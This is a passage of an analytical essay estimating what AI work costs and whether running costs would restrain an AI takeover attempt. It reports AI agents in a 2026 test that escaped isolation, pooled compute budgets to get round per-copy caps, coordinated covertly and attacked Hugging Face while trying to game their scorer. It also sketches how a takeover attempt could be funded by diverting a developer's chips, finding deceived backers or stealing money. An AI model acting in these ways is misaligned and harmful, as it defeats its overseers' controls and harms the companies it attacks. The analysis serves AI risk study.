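A small gain in quality saves far more here than cheaper computing. In slides about the study, Patwardhan, Dias and Proehl report that better prompting and related improvements raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. An increase from 39% to 44% would cut the cost of a usable result by about $25, more than 30 times the price of an attempt.

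The tests also leave out some of the work that employers pay for. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* points out that each model had only one chance at each task, while real work involves several rounds of changes and has to fit in with what other people are doing. Each extra round would add to the cost of both the AI and the person supervising it, so the figures don't show what it costs to replace an employee.

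### Companies that spend more on AI than on staff

In spring 2026, news reports suggested that AI already cost some companies more than their employees did. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that his team's compute costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". The article also reported that Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, had already used up his full 2026 AI budget because of token costs. *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Naga as saying he was "back to the drawing board" when discussing Uber's move to AI coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

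Catanzaro leads work on applied deep learning, and a team that develops AI uses large amounts of compute for training and experiments. Those chips are equipment, like a physics laboratory's accelerator, which can cost more than the physicists without replacing them. Catanzaro did not say how the cost divided between training and inference, or how much of the computing did work that people would otherwise have done. Uber's case shows only that the company used more AI than it had planned for. The reports do not include what its engineers earn, so they do not establish that AI cost more than the engineers.

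To compare the cost of AI with the cost of workers, a company would also need to know how much work the AI did. Imagine a company that spends $25 million a year on 100 engineers, at $250,000 each, and $30 million a year on AI. If the AI does work that would have taken another 300 engineers, it costs $100,000 per engineer replaced, less than half the salary. If it does the work of only 30, it costs $1 million per engineer, four times the salary.

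Rogelberg cites Svanberg and colleagues' 23% figure for vision tasks as support for Catanzaro's experience, but that figure mostly reflects set-up costs. Her article has better evidence about prices. Keith Lee, a professor at the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence, told her that flat subscription fees may not cover what heavy users cost AI companies. Those fees could therefore rise. Fees for AI software had already risen by 20% to 37% in a year, according to Tropic, a company that helps businesses manage their spending.

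The reports show that companies will approve very large AI bills and sometimes cut jobs to help pay for them. Meta told staff it would lay off about 8,000 people, partly to offset its other investments. People can lose jobs this way even if AI does none of their work, so layoffs at companies that spend heavily on AI are weak evidence that AI has become cheaper than the workers.

### What happens on longer tasks

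Some analysts expect AI to become much more expensive than people as tasks get longer, because agents fail more often on long tasks. Their model starts from an idea in Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to make an irreparable mistake in every hour of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon. An agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of 16-hour tasks.

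If the employer repeats failed attempts until one works, the average cost is:

cost per success = hourly cost of an attempt × task length × 2^(task length ÷ time horizon)

The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's pay grows only in proportion to it. The agent therefore becomes more expensive than the person on long enough tasks, no matter how cheap it is on short ones. If an attempt costs $10 per human-equivalent hour, a person costs $120 an hour and the agent's horizon is four hours, the agent becomes more expensive at about 14 hours.

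Halving the price of an attempt adds only one horizon, which is four hours here, to the break-even length, while doubling the horizon doubles that length. Price cuts help even less if a person has to check every attempt. If each check takes a tenth of the time the task would take a person, AI is cheaper only for tasks of up to about 10 hours, and free computing would raise that limit only to about 13 hours. In this model, reliability matters far more than price in determining when employers can automate long tasks.

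The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant. METR's data do not fit this very well. A constant risk would make the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was a quarter to a sixth. The curve they fitted to the data falls more steeply at first, but much more slowly on very long tasks:

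chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

Here β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86. The table compares the average cost per success under each curve. It uses the same prices and four-hour horizon as before and assumes no checking.

| Task length | Person | AI, constant risk of failure | AI, METR's type of curve |
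|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $480 | $80 | $80 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $320 | $225 |
| 16 hours | $1,920 | $2,560 | $690 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $410,000 | $3,300 |
| 80 hours | $9,600 | $839 million | $11,000 |

With METR's type of curve, the agent stays cheaper than a person on tasks of up to about 65 hours, instead of 14. METR chose that shape before fitting it, so the fit does not prove that the shape is right. Nobody has run enough attempts at very long tasks to know how often agents succeed on them. The very large figures in the constant-risk column come entirely from extending a curve far beyond the data.

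Retrying is also less predictable than either curve implies. METR's review cites results for AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, which solved almost no problems in one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If every problem had the same chance of success on each try, and 1,000 tries solved 15% of them, a million tries would solve practically all of them. Instead, most remained unsolved. In METR's experiment on its own software, models failed all 30 attempts at a simple job that took maintainers less than five minutes. The cost per success on a task like that has no upper limit.

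Another of the model's assumptions, that people always succeed, makes AI look worse than it is. The people METR tested often failed on longer tasks, and their time horizon was only about 1.5 hours when measured in the same way as the AI models'. METR thinks this figure is too low because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task, but a fair comparison would still include some human failures.

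Employers can also divide long tasks into parts. If the 16-hour task in the table can be split into four four-hour parts, and someone can tell whether each part is right before the next one starts, the computing costs $320 instead of $2,560. If checking each attempt takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do that part, the checking adds $384, for a total of $704, compared with $1,920 for the person. Some work can't be divided like this, because mistakes in an early part become visible only at the end.

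Even where long tasks are expensive, as the model predicts, their cost gives little support to the takeover argument. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a very high cost per success, but it would not be capable of takeover, because a failed attempt may alert people and leave no chance for a second. A system could be both dangerous and uneconomic only if a single attempt were expensive and also likely to work, for example because the system used huge amounts of compute to plan and check each step. Ord's rates near the plateau are the closest measurements to this case, but those models succeeded only half the time, on tasks of about two hours or less.

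## How fast does the cost of a given ability fall?

Ord's hourly rates describe models at their release, when they were among the best available. The strong form of the takeover argument also depends on how long an ability stays that expensive. Estimates of how fast the cost falls range from 7% to 900-fold a year, mainly because some researchers measure the price of a token, others the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, and others the cost of running the best system available.

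### Why the best system can cost more while tokens get cheaper

The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens the model uses and the price of each token. The invented figures below show that the two can move in opposite directions.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: best model, which scores 60% | $10 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| Year 2: cheapest model that scores 60% | $2 | 5,000 | $0.01 |
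| Year 2: best model, which scores 80% | $5 | 100,000 | $0.50 |

Tokens became cheaper for everyone, and scoring 60% now costs a tenth of what it did. But a customer who always uses the best model pays five times as much per question as before, because the new model uses ten times as many tokens.

For the takeover argument, the cost of the best system is a guide to what the first takeover-capable AI would cost when it appears. How fast the cost of that system's abilities then falls determines how soon employers could afford it. The price per token isn't enough to estimate either, and it can even rise while an ability gets cheaper. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million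 output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, because each token cost nearly three times as much.

Token prices are an especially poor guide to the cost of agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents that write software cost far more than models that chat about code or answer questions about it, mostly because of the text the agents read. At each step, an agent's model reprocesses the accumulated files and earlier results, which is expensive even with a discount for text it has already processed. Costs also varied widely between attempts at the same problem.

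### How fast token prices have fallen

The fastest declines come from the early years of commercial language models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a calculation from Stanford University's AI Index that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This is a fall of about 19-fold a year.

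Epoch AI's token-price series uses the same approach for several levels of performance, following the cheapest model that reaches each one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. But the series leaves out how many tokens a model uses, so it understates the cost of using a reasoning model that is cheap per token but uses many more tokens. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI called the series less than ideal evidence for this reason, and because developers may have trained their models with the benchmarks in mind.

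*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, found a much slower decline. A simple index that follows each model's price from month to month fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Companies seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, and the simple index misses that improvement. Zhu therefore used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability, and 21,024 posted prices to calculate how the price of a constant level of capability changed. That price fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%).

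That rate depends heavily on the months included. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the rate to 35% a year, and adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, although Zhu attributes that jump to a change in the source of the prices. The rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten that link older models to newer ones showed signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models but lowered the estimated decline to around 30% a year.

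Zhu's main index covers the whole market, including models that few buyers would choose for a given job. An employer replacing a worker would look for the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu also calculated the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of capability. These prices fell by 37% and 57% a year, still far more slowly than in Epoch's series.

### The cost of reaching a fixed score

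The cost of an ability depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks with the lowest price any provider charged for those tokens. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They discarded any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell.

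On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix in real software projects, was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because fixing software is much closer to paid work than answering exam questions is.

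In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. The threefold fall on FrontierMath over eight months equals about fivefold a year. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to use. Two years later, the same job would cost $500 if costs fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

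A larger study from the same institute, Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), found a faster decline. It estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell fastest in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest in games, at 7- to 10-fold. The main data begin in 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to late 2021.

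The 13-fold average combines a steep early fall and a slower later one. When a model first reaches a new level of performance, the cost of that level falls 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of the lowest only 1.7-fold. Zhu's minimum capability levels date from January 2025, and newer models had long surpassed them by the end of the data, which may explain part of the slower decline.

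This pattern weakens the strong form of the takeover argument, because the cost of a newly dangerous ability would be falling at its fastest. However, Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins. A developer running its own model pays for the computing but not the margin, so the model would have been cheaper to use inside the company from the start.

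Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it was rising or falling. One version of the index fell and two rose, and every confidence interval included zero. Zhu had token counts from only July and August 2026 and applied them to all the earlier months, so the method could not detect a model using fewer tokens over time. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version and says the new figures cannot test Epoch's estimate.

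### The cost of the best system

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks, and the cost of running it rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The questions stayed the same, so the increase came from the models, which were larger and generated more tokens for each question. Only five to seven models per benchmark set a record, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than its rate.

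Some of the progress on these benchmarks therefore came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, among models that offered the best value at the time, scores improved only about half as fast at constant cost. In mathematics and software, holding cost constant made much less difference. A model that cost 10 cents to run on the AIME-style problems did about as well as a $1 model had three months earlier.

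A new model can cost more to use than its predecessor without having higher list prices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Anthropic cut its charge for storing reusable text by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1. The model still cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because it produced longer answers and more reasoning.

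A company's total AI bill can also rise because its staff use more AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Like Uber's AI budget, these totals don't measure the cost per task.

Whether the best systems keep getting more expensive to run depends partly on how developers improve them. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, helps mainly by teaching the model to use longer outputs well, so its gains come with higher running costs. From charts that OpenAI published with o1, he also estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. On a mathematics test,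 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do, but it doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from one axis of the charts and there are few data points. In another study, at a much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gains from the same increase in compute. Epoch AI's main objection is that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, so he left out how quickly others made the same performance cheaper.

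### Two benchmarks, from expensive to cheap

The clearest example of an ability that at first cost far more than human labor comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize, which runs the test, paid people about $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, at $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute, it solved 87.5%, at $4,560 per puzzle, or about 900 times what a person cost.

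These costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. OpenAI never sold the preview version, so ARC Prize used other models' prices. Its first estimate for the expensive setting was about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which raised the estimate to as much as $30,000, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560 for the same run.

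For the cheaper setting, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for that run. That is about $600 per million tokens, so the figure still seems to use the March price. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $22 per puzzle. A rate of decline calculated from o3's first result therefore depends on the starting price chosen, and that choice can change the answer as much as a year or more of falling costs.

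The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 was a different version, so it can't be compared directly with the preview. The evidence is clearer at lower scores. The Decoder reported that o4-mini solved 21% of the puzzles at about five cents per puzzle attempted, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle, 220 times as much, for a similar result. Including its failures, o4-mini cost about 24 cents per puzzle solved, well below the $5 that a person cost, but it could not solve most of the puzzles.

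The record of costs at a constant score is longer for GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, in line with the steep early decline Roodman and Bye found elsewhere.

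In the GPQA case, however, the ability was cheap from the beginning, since 30 cents would not have deterred an employer who needed an answer to a hard science question in January 2025. Only the ARC result began at a cost well above a person's, about five times as much even when the AI made just six attempts per puzzle. Public rankings may leave out other cases like it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a newer test, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

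### Why costs fall

The cost of a task can be split into three parts:

cost of a task = tokens used × chip time per token × price of chip time

*Distillation* reduces the chip time per token. A developer trains a new model on the best answers of an expensive one, as in the process Gwern described, but the new model is also smaller. It has fewer weights, so it needs fewer calculations for each token.

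Developers can reduce the number of tokens a model uses by training it to reach the same answer in fewer steps. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out any steps, so some tasks that once took a long chain of reasoning no longer do.

More efficient serving gets more tokens out of the same chips. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Other methods reduce the memory a model needs to track earlier text, or let it skip parts of that text. Many newer models also use a *mixture of experts*, which divides the network into sections and runs only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models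 (those anyone can download and run), these models offered much of the best value, except at the lowest costs.

Better chips do more calculations per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of chips used in machine learning doubled about every two years. Chips that work with less precise numbers raised performance per dollar further, by up to a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues use a similar rate, in which the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year.

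They also estimated how much each cause contributed. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The fall in open-weight prices therefore mostly excludes the effect of shrinking profit margins. Removing the gains from hardware leaves the contribution of better software and models.

| Fall in cost per year | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style problems |
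|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Software and model improvements cut the cost roughly threefold a year, compared with 1.4-fold for chips. In mathematics, the fall is much smaller among open-weight models alone than among all models, which may mean that competition cut the prices of the other models. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

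Not all of these causes would help someone with a fixed copy of a model's weights, such as a thief. More efficient serving and better chips would make that model cheaper to run, but distillation would require training a new one.

### What could slow the decline

Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however well it is trained. That would limit how much distillation can save, and once developers got close to that size, further savings would have to come from elsewhere. Nobody knows what the size is, and it may be larger for a system that has to plan over weeks than for one that answers exam questions.

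Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, failing more often on problems unlike those they trained on. Benchmarks can hide this because distilled models do disproportionately well on them. A small model might match a larger one's score on GPQA Diamond and still be much worse at an unfamiliar job. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, according to the full study behind Roodman and Bye's article, "benchmark-maxxing", or optimizing models for popular tests, cannot explain the whole decline. Because of it, the cost of real work could still be falling more slowly than 13-fold a year.

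An employer using a model that fails unexpectedly must also pay to check its work and fix its mistakes, and those costs do not fall 13-fold a year. A takeover attempt would also require reliability in situations that no benchmark covers. So even if an expensive model could take over, the cheap models that match its test scores a year later might not be able to.

Prices may also understate what AI costs to provide, as Keith Lee warned about subscription fees. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so subsidies to users may explain some of the fall in prices.

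Finally, the price of chip time depends on demand as well as on how good the chips are. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year, far faster than chips improve. If chips or the electricity to run them are scarce, their owners can charge more. This is the effect in the Citadel Securities argument, and it could cancel out part of the savings from software. Suppose chip rents doubled every year for three years, while better software and models reduced the chip time for a task 3.2-fold a year. Rents would be eight times higher, but the task would need only about a thirty-third of the chip time, so it would cost about a quarter of what it did at the start.

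## What would a takeover attempt cost to run?

Until developers make it cheaper, the first AI able to attempt a takeover might cost hundreds or thousands of dollars an hour. The third premise of the takeover argument is that an attempt could go ahead anyway, because it is a single project with a bill that someone could cover. The bill is:

cost of the attempt = number of copies × hours each copy works × price per hour

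Suppose AI work costs $1,000 per human-equivalent hour, about 20 times what an average hour of work costs a US employer. A takeover attempt by 100 copies working at human pace, around the clock, for 90 days would take 216,000 hours and cost $216 million. Using the same AI to replace one million workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $2 trillion a year, compared with $100 billion for the human workers at $50 an hour. The takeover attempt would cost about one nine-thousandth as much as a year of that automation.

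Running a copy faster does not change the total cost. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person costs ten times as much per hour as one that works at human speed, but it finishes a 90-day job in nine days.

The table shows what 90 days of round-the-clock work would cost at other prices and with other numbers of copies.

| Copies | $10 an hour | $100 an hour | $1,000 an hour | $10,000 an hour |
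|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $216,000 | $2.2 million | $21.6 million | $216 million |
| 100 | $2.2 million | $21.6 million | $216 million | $2.2 billion |
| 10,000 | $216 million | $2.2 billion | $21.6 billion | $216 billion |
| 1 million | $21.6 billion | $216 billion | $2.2 trillion | $21.6 trillion |

The number of copies matters as much as the price. If an attempt needed 10,000 copies instead of 100, at $1,000 an hour each, only governments and the largest companies could pay for it. Time matters too, since 100 copies working for three years at that price would cost $2.6 billion. The formula covers only the AI's own work, so any people or equipment would cost extra.

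### How the bill compares with developers' budgets

Using $216 million worth of computing is not unusual for an AI developer. A thousand researchers would use that much in 90 days if each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, $2,400 worth a day at list prices.

An actual bill exists for running about 100 copies of an AI agent. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source project OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, runs roughly 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a team of three. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that they used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, at a cost of $1,305,088.81. If all 100 ran continuously, each cost about $18 per hour of running time, and 90 days at that rate would cost $3.9 million. Nobody measured how much human work the agents did, so the $18 is not a price per human-equivalent hour.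 The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that OpenAI pays the bill and treats it as a research investment.

A developer may run out of chips before it runs out of money. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies of it. Suppose the number is one million. If a model gets its ability by using 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only 10,000 copies, and a takeover attempt with 100 copies needs 1% of the chips. If the model uses 10,000 times more, 100 copies need all of them. Running those copies could fit the developer's budget and still leave no chips for anything else, which people at the company would notice.

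### Why wages drop out

An employer compares the price of AI with a wage because hiring someone is another way to get the same work done. An AI system attempting a takeover has no such alternative. The value of the attempt to the system depends on what it could do with the control it gained, and wages don't affect that. Running costs would prevent the attempt only if the system couldn't get enough money or chip time to cover them.

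If wages doubled, employers would automate sooner, but a takeover attempt would be no more or less affordable. An employer also needs AI to be cheaper than a worker for every hour of work, while a takeover attempt has to cover its high running cost for only a limited number of hours. If AI costs $1,000 an hour, the employer loses $950 on each hour that a $50 worker could have done, and replacing a million workers takes two billion such hours a year.

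A system planning a takeover may get only one attempt, so it would have reason to spend more on avoiding mistakes. For example, if each of the 100 copies had three more checking its work, the cost would rise to $864 million.

Human wages could still affect the cost, because an attempt might include routine work that people would do for less than the AI's $1,000 an hour. If people did half of the 216,000 hours at $50 an hour, the total would fall from $216 million to about $113 million. But they might also work out what they were helping with and report it.

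### Who would pay

The developer would most likely pay for a takeover attempt, because it already owns the chips. Instead of buying computing power, the system would misuse chip time that the company meant for other work. This would slow the company's experiments or raise its electricity bill. The limit on the attempt would then be how much chip time the system could divert before someone stopped it.

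Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Anyone can download open-weight models, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, estimates that the best of them trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. The estimate covers only hacking, and the institute warns that open models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability.

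A human backer could pay for the computing, either knowingly or thinking it was for something else. Governments have spent comparable amounts on single covert projects. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, cites an estimate that designing Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, cost about $100 million. But a backer who understood that the AI would end up in control would have little reason to pay, so the AI would need a backer who was deceived or overconfident about keeping control. Human wages would also still matter to some extent, because the backer could hire human experts instead. If AI cost more than the experts, the backer would want it only for work that people could not do or could not keep secret.

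An AI system could also try to earn the money by working, but one that costs $1,000 an hour to run and does work worth $54 an hour loses $946 every hour. A system too expensive to replace workers is also too expensive to support itself by doing their jobs. It would need income that does not depend on hours worked, and Vauda gives two examples. A company that buys undisclosed software flaws offers up to $7 million for a complete set that opens an iPhone, enough to run 100 copies for just under three days. North Korea is credited with stealing $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than nine times the $216 million bill. A state carried out those thefts, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could do the same and keep the money.

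### What a simulated network attack cost

The best cost figures for harmful AI work come from tests. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first access to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a restricted release, was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

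AISI later priced a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. None of these four models completed the attack, and *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) found no published price for a run that did. Crosley estimates that an attempt with Mythos Preview cost a few hundred dollars, because its list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6. A figure of $12,500 per attempt that circulated in April was too high because it charged every token at Mythos Preview's output price. The token budget also counts the text a model reads, which costs a fifth as much.

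At five times $85, or $425, per attempt, 3 successes in 10 comes to about $1,400 for each completed attack, and 6 in 10 comes to about $710. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, so the AI cost roughly $35 to $70 per human-equivalent hour. The blog post *Security Jujitsu* quotes an earlier AISI paper as putting the human time at about 14 hours, which would raise the range to about $50 to $100. On either estimate, Mythos Preview's first successes cost about as much per hour as a skilled employee, far less than $1,000 an hour, before any further fall in price.

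The models did not work especially fast either. Citing the paper, Bowley reports in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that the best run by Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and lasted about 10 hours. It completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert roughly 6 hours. The run therefore cost about $13 per human-equivalent hour, and the model worked at a little over half of human pace.

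Inference scaling also works for hacking. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and in other AISI tests, models solved about 8% of tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found large gains in cybersecurity, mathematics and other fields when models were given 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. So spending more on an attempt can raise its chance of success. A $40,000 run might get past a step where a $400 run would stop, although GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 with plenty of its budget left.

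All of these prices are for an easy target. The simulated network had no defenders, triggering an alarm carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, so the cost of doing that is unknown. AISI also set up and directed these tests, and none was an attempt at takeover.

### The Hugging Face incident

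In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. They had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test used a very hard set of tasks called ExploitGym and weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models.

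OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and METR (2026), which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

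OpenAI paid for all of this without meaning to. Each agent had a limited computing budget, but Axios reports that when the agent that set up the message board was running low, it passed its work to a new agent with more computing left. By pooling their budgets, agents could carry on a project that would have exceeded any one agent's limit. A cap on each copy therefore does little to restrain a takeover attempt unless the developer also prevents copies from combining their work.

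The computing was probably cheap. It would have cost about $260,000 if each of the 1,200 agents used 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's test, at $2.16 per million, the average price Steinberger's team paid. The true cost could be several times higher, because OpenAI says the agents behind the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

Finding out what had happened cost far more than the attack itself. Vauda reports that OpenAI used three million chip-hours to analyze over seven billion log entries, and that experts consulted by Fortune valued this at $4 million to $15 million, most likely around $7 million. That is about 27 times the $260,000 estimate for the attack. Vauda calculates that defense cost 350 times as much as attack, but this compares the $7 million with the $20,000 that Mythos Preview needed to find an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, which was unrelated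 work.

The agents in this incident were trying to pass their test, not to take over. They had already worked out how to get the answers, but believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that program. OpenAI says its scoring did not include this check, so the attack did not improve the agents' results.

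Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with earlier cases of AI cheating on tests, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to takeover. She worries that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control as the company gives them more of its work. In that scenario, the company would pay all the running costs of the attempt and supply the better models.

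Her percentage is a personal impression of how far the agents' cooperation and ambition had come, not a measure of their ability to seize power. She expects AI agents to be able to maintain a hidden operation within about six months, which is only the first step. Commenters on her post doubted that the known ways of taking over by force would be available that soon.

### Where cost still restrains an attempt

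A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so its owner spreads them over a group of chips with very fast connections between them. This sets a minimum cost, however few copies are running. Fortune's valuation implies a price of $1.33 to $5 per chip-hour. If a model needed 72 linked chips, its owner would pay $96 to $360 an hour to run even one copy. A developer can divide that cost among many customers' requests, but someone running a few copies also has to pay for the spare capacity. Ordinary computers hacked by a thief would be a poor substitute, because internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center.

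AI that costs more to run generally needs more chips. If the whole price of $1,000 an hour went on chips, one copy would use 200 to 750 of them, and 100 copies would need 20,000 to 75,000 for three months. At $10 an hour, 100 copies would need only 200 to 750 chips, which a small company could rent. So the high running costs that keep AI from replacing workers also give some protection against a takeover attempt from outside the developer, because few organizations have tens of thousands of suitable chips to rent out or lose.

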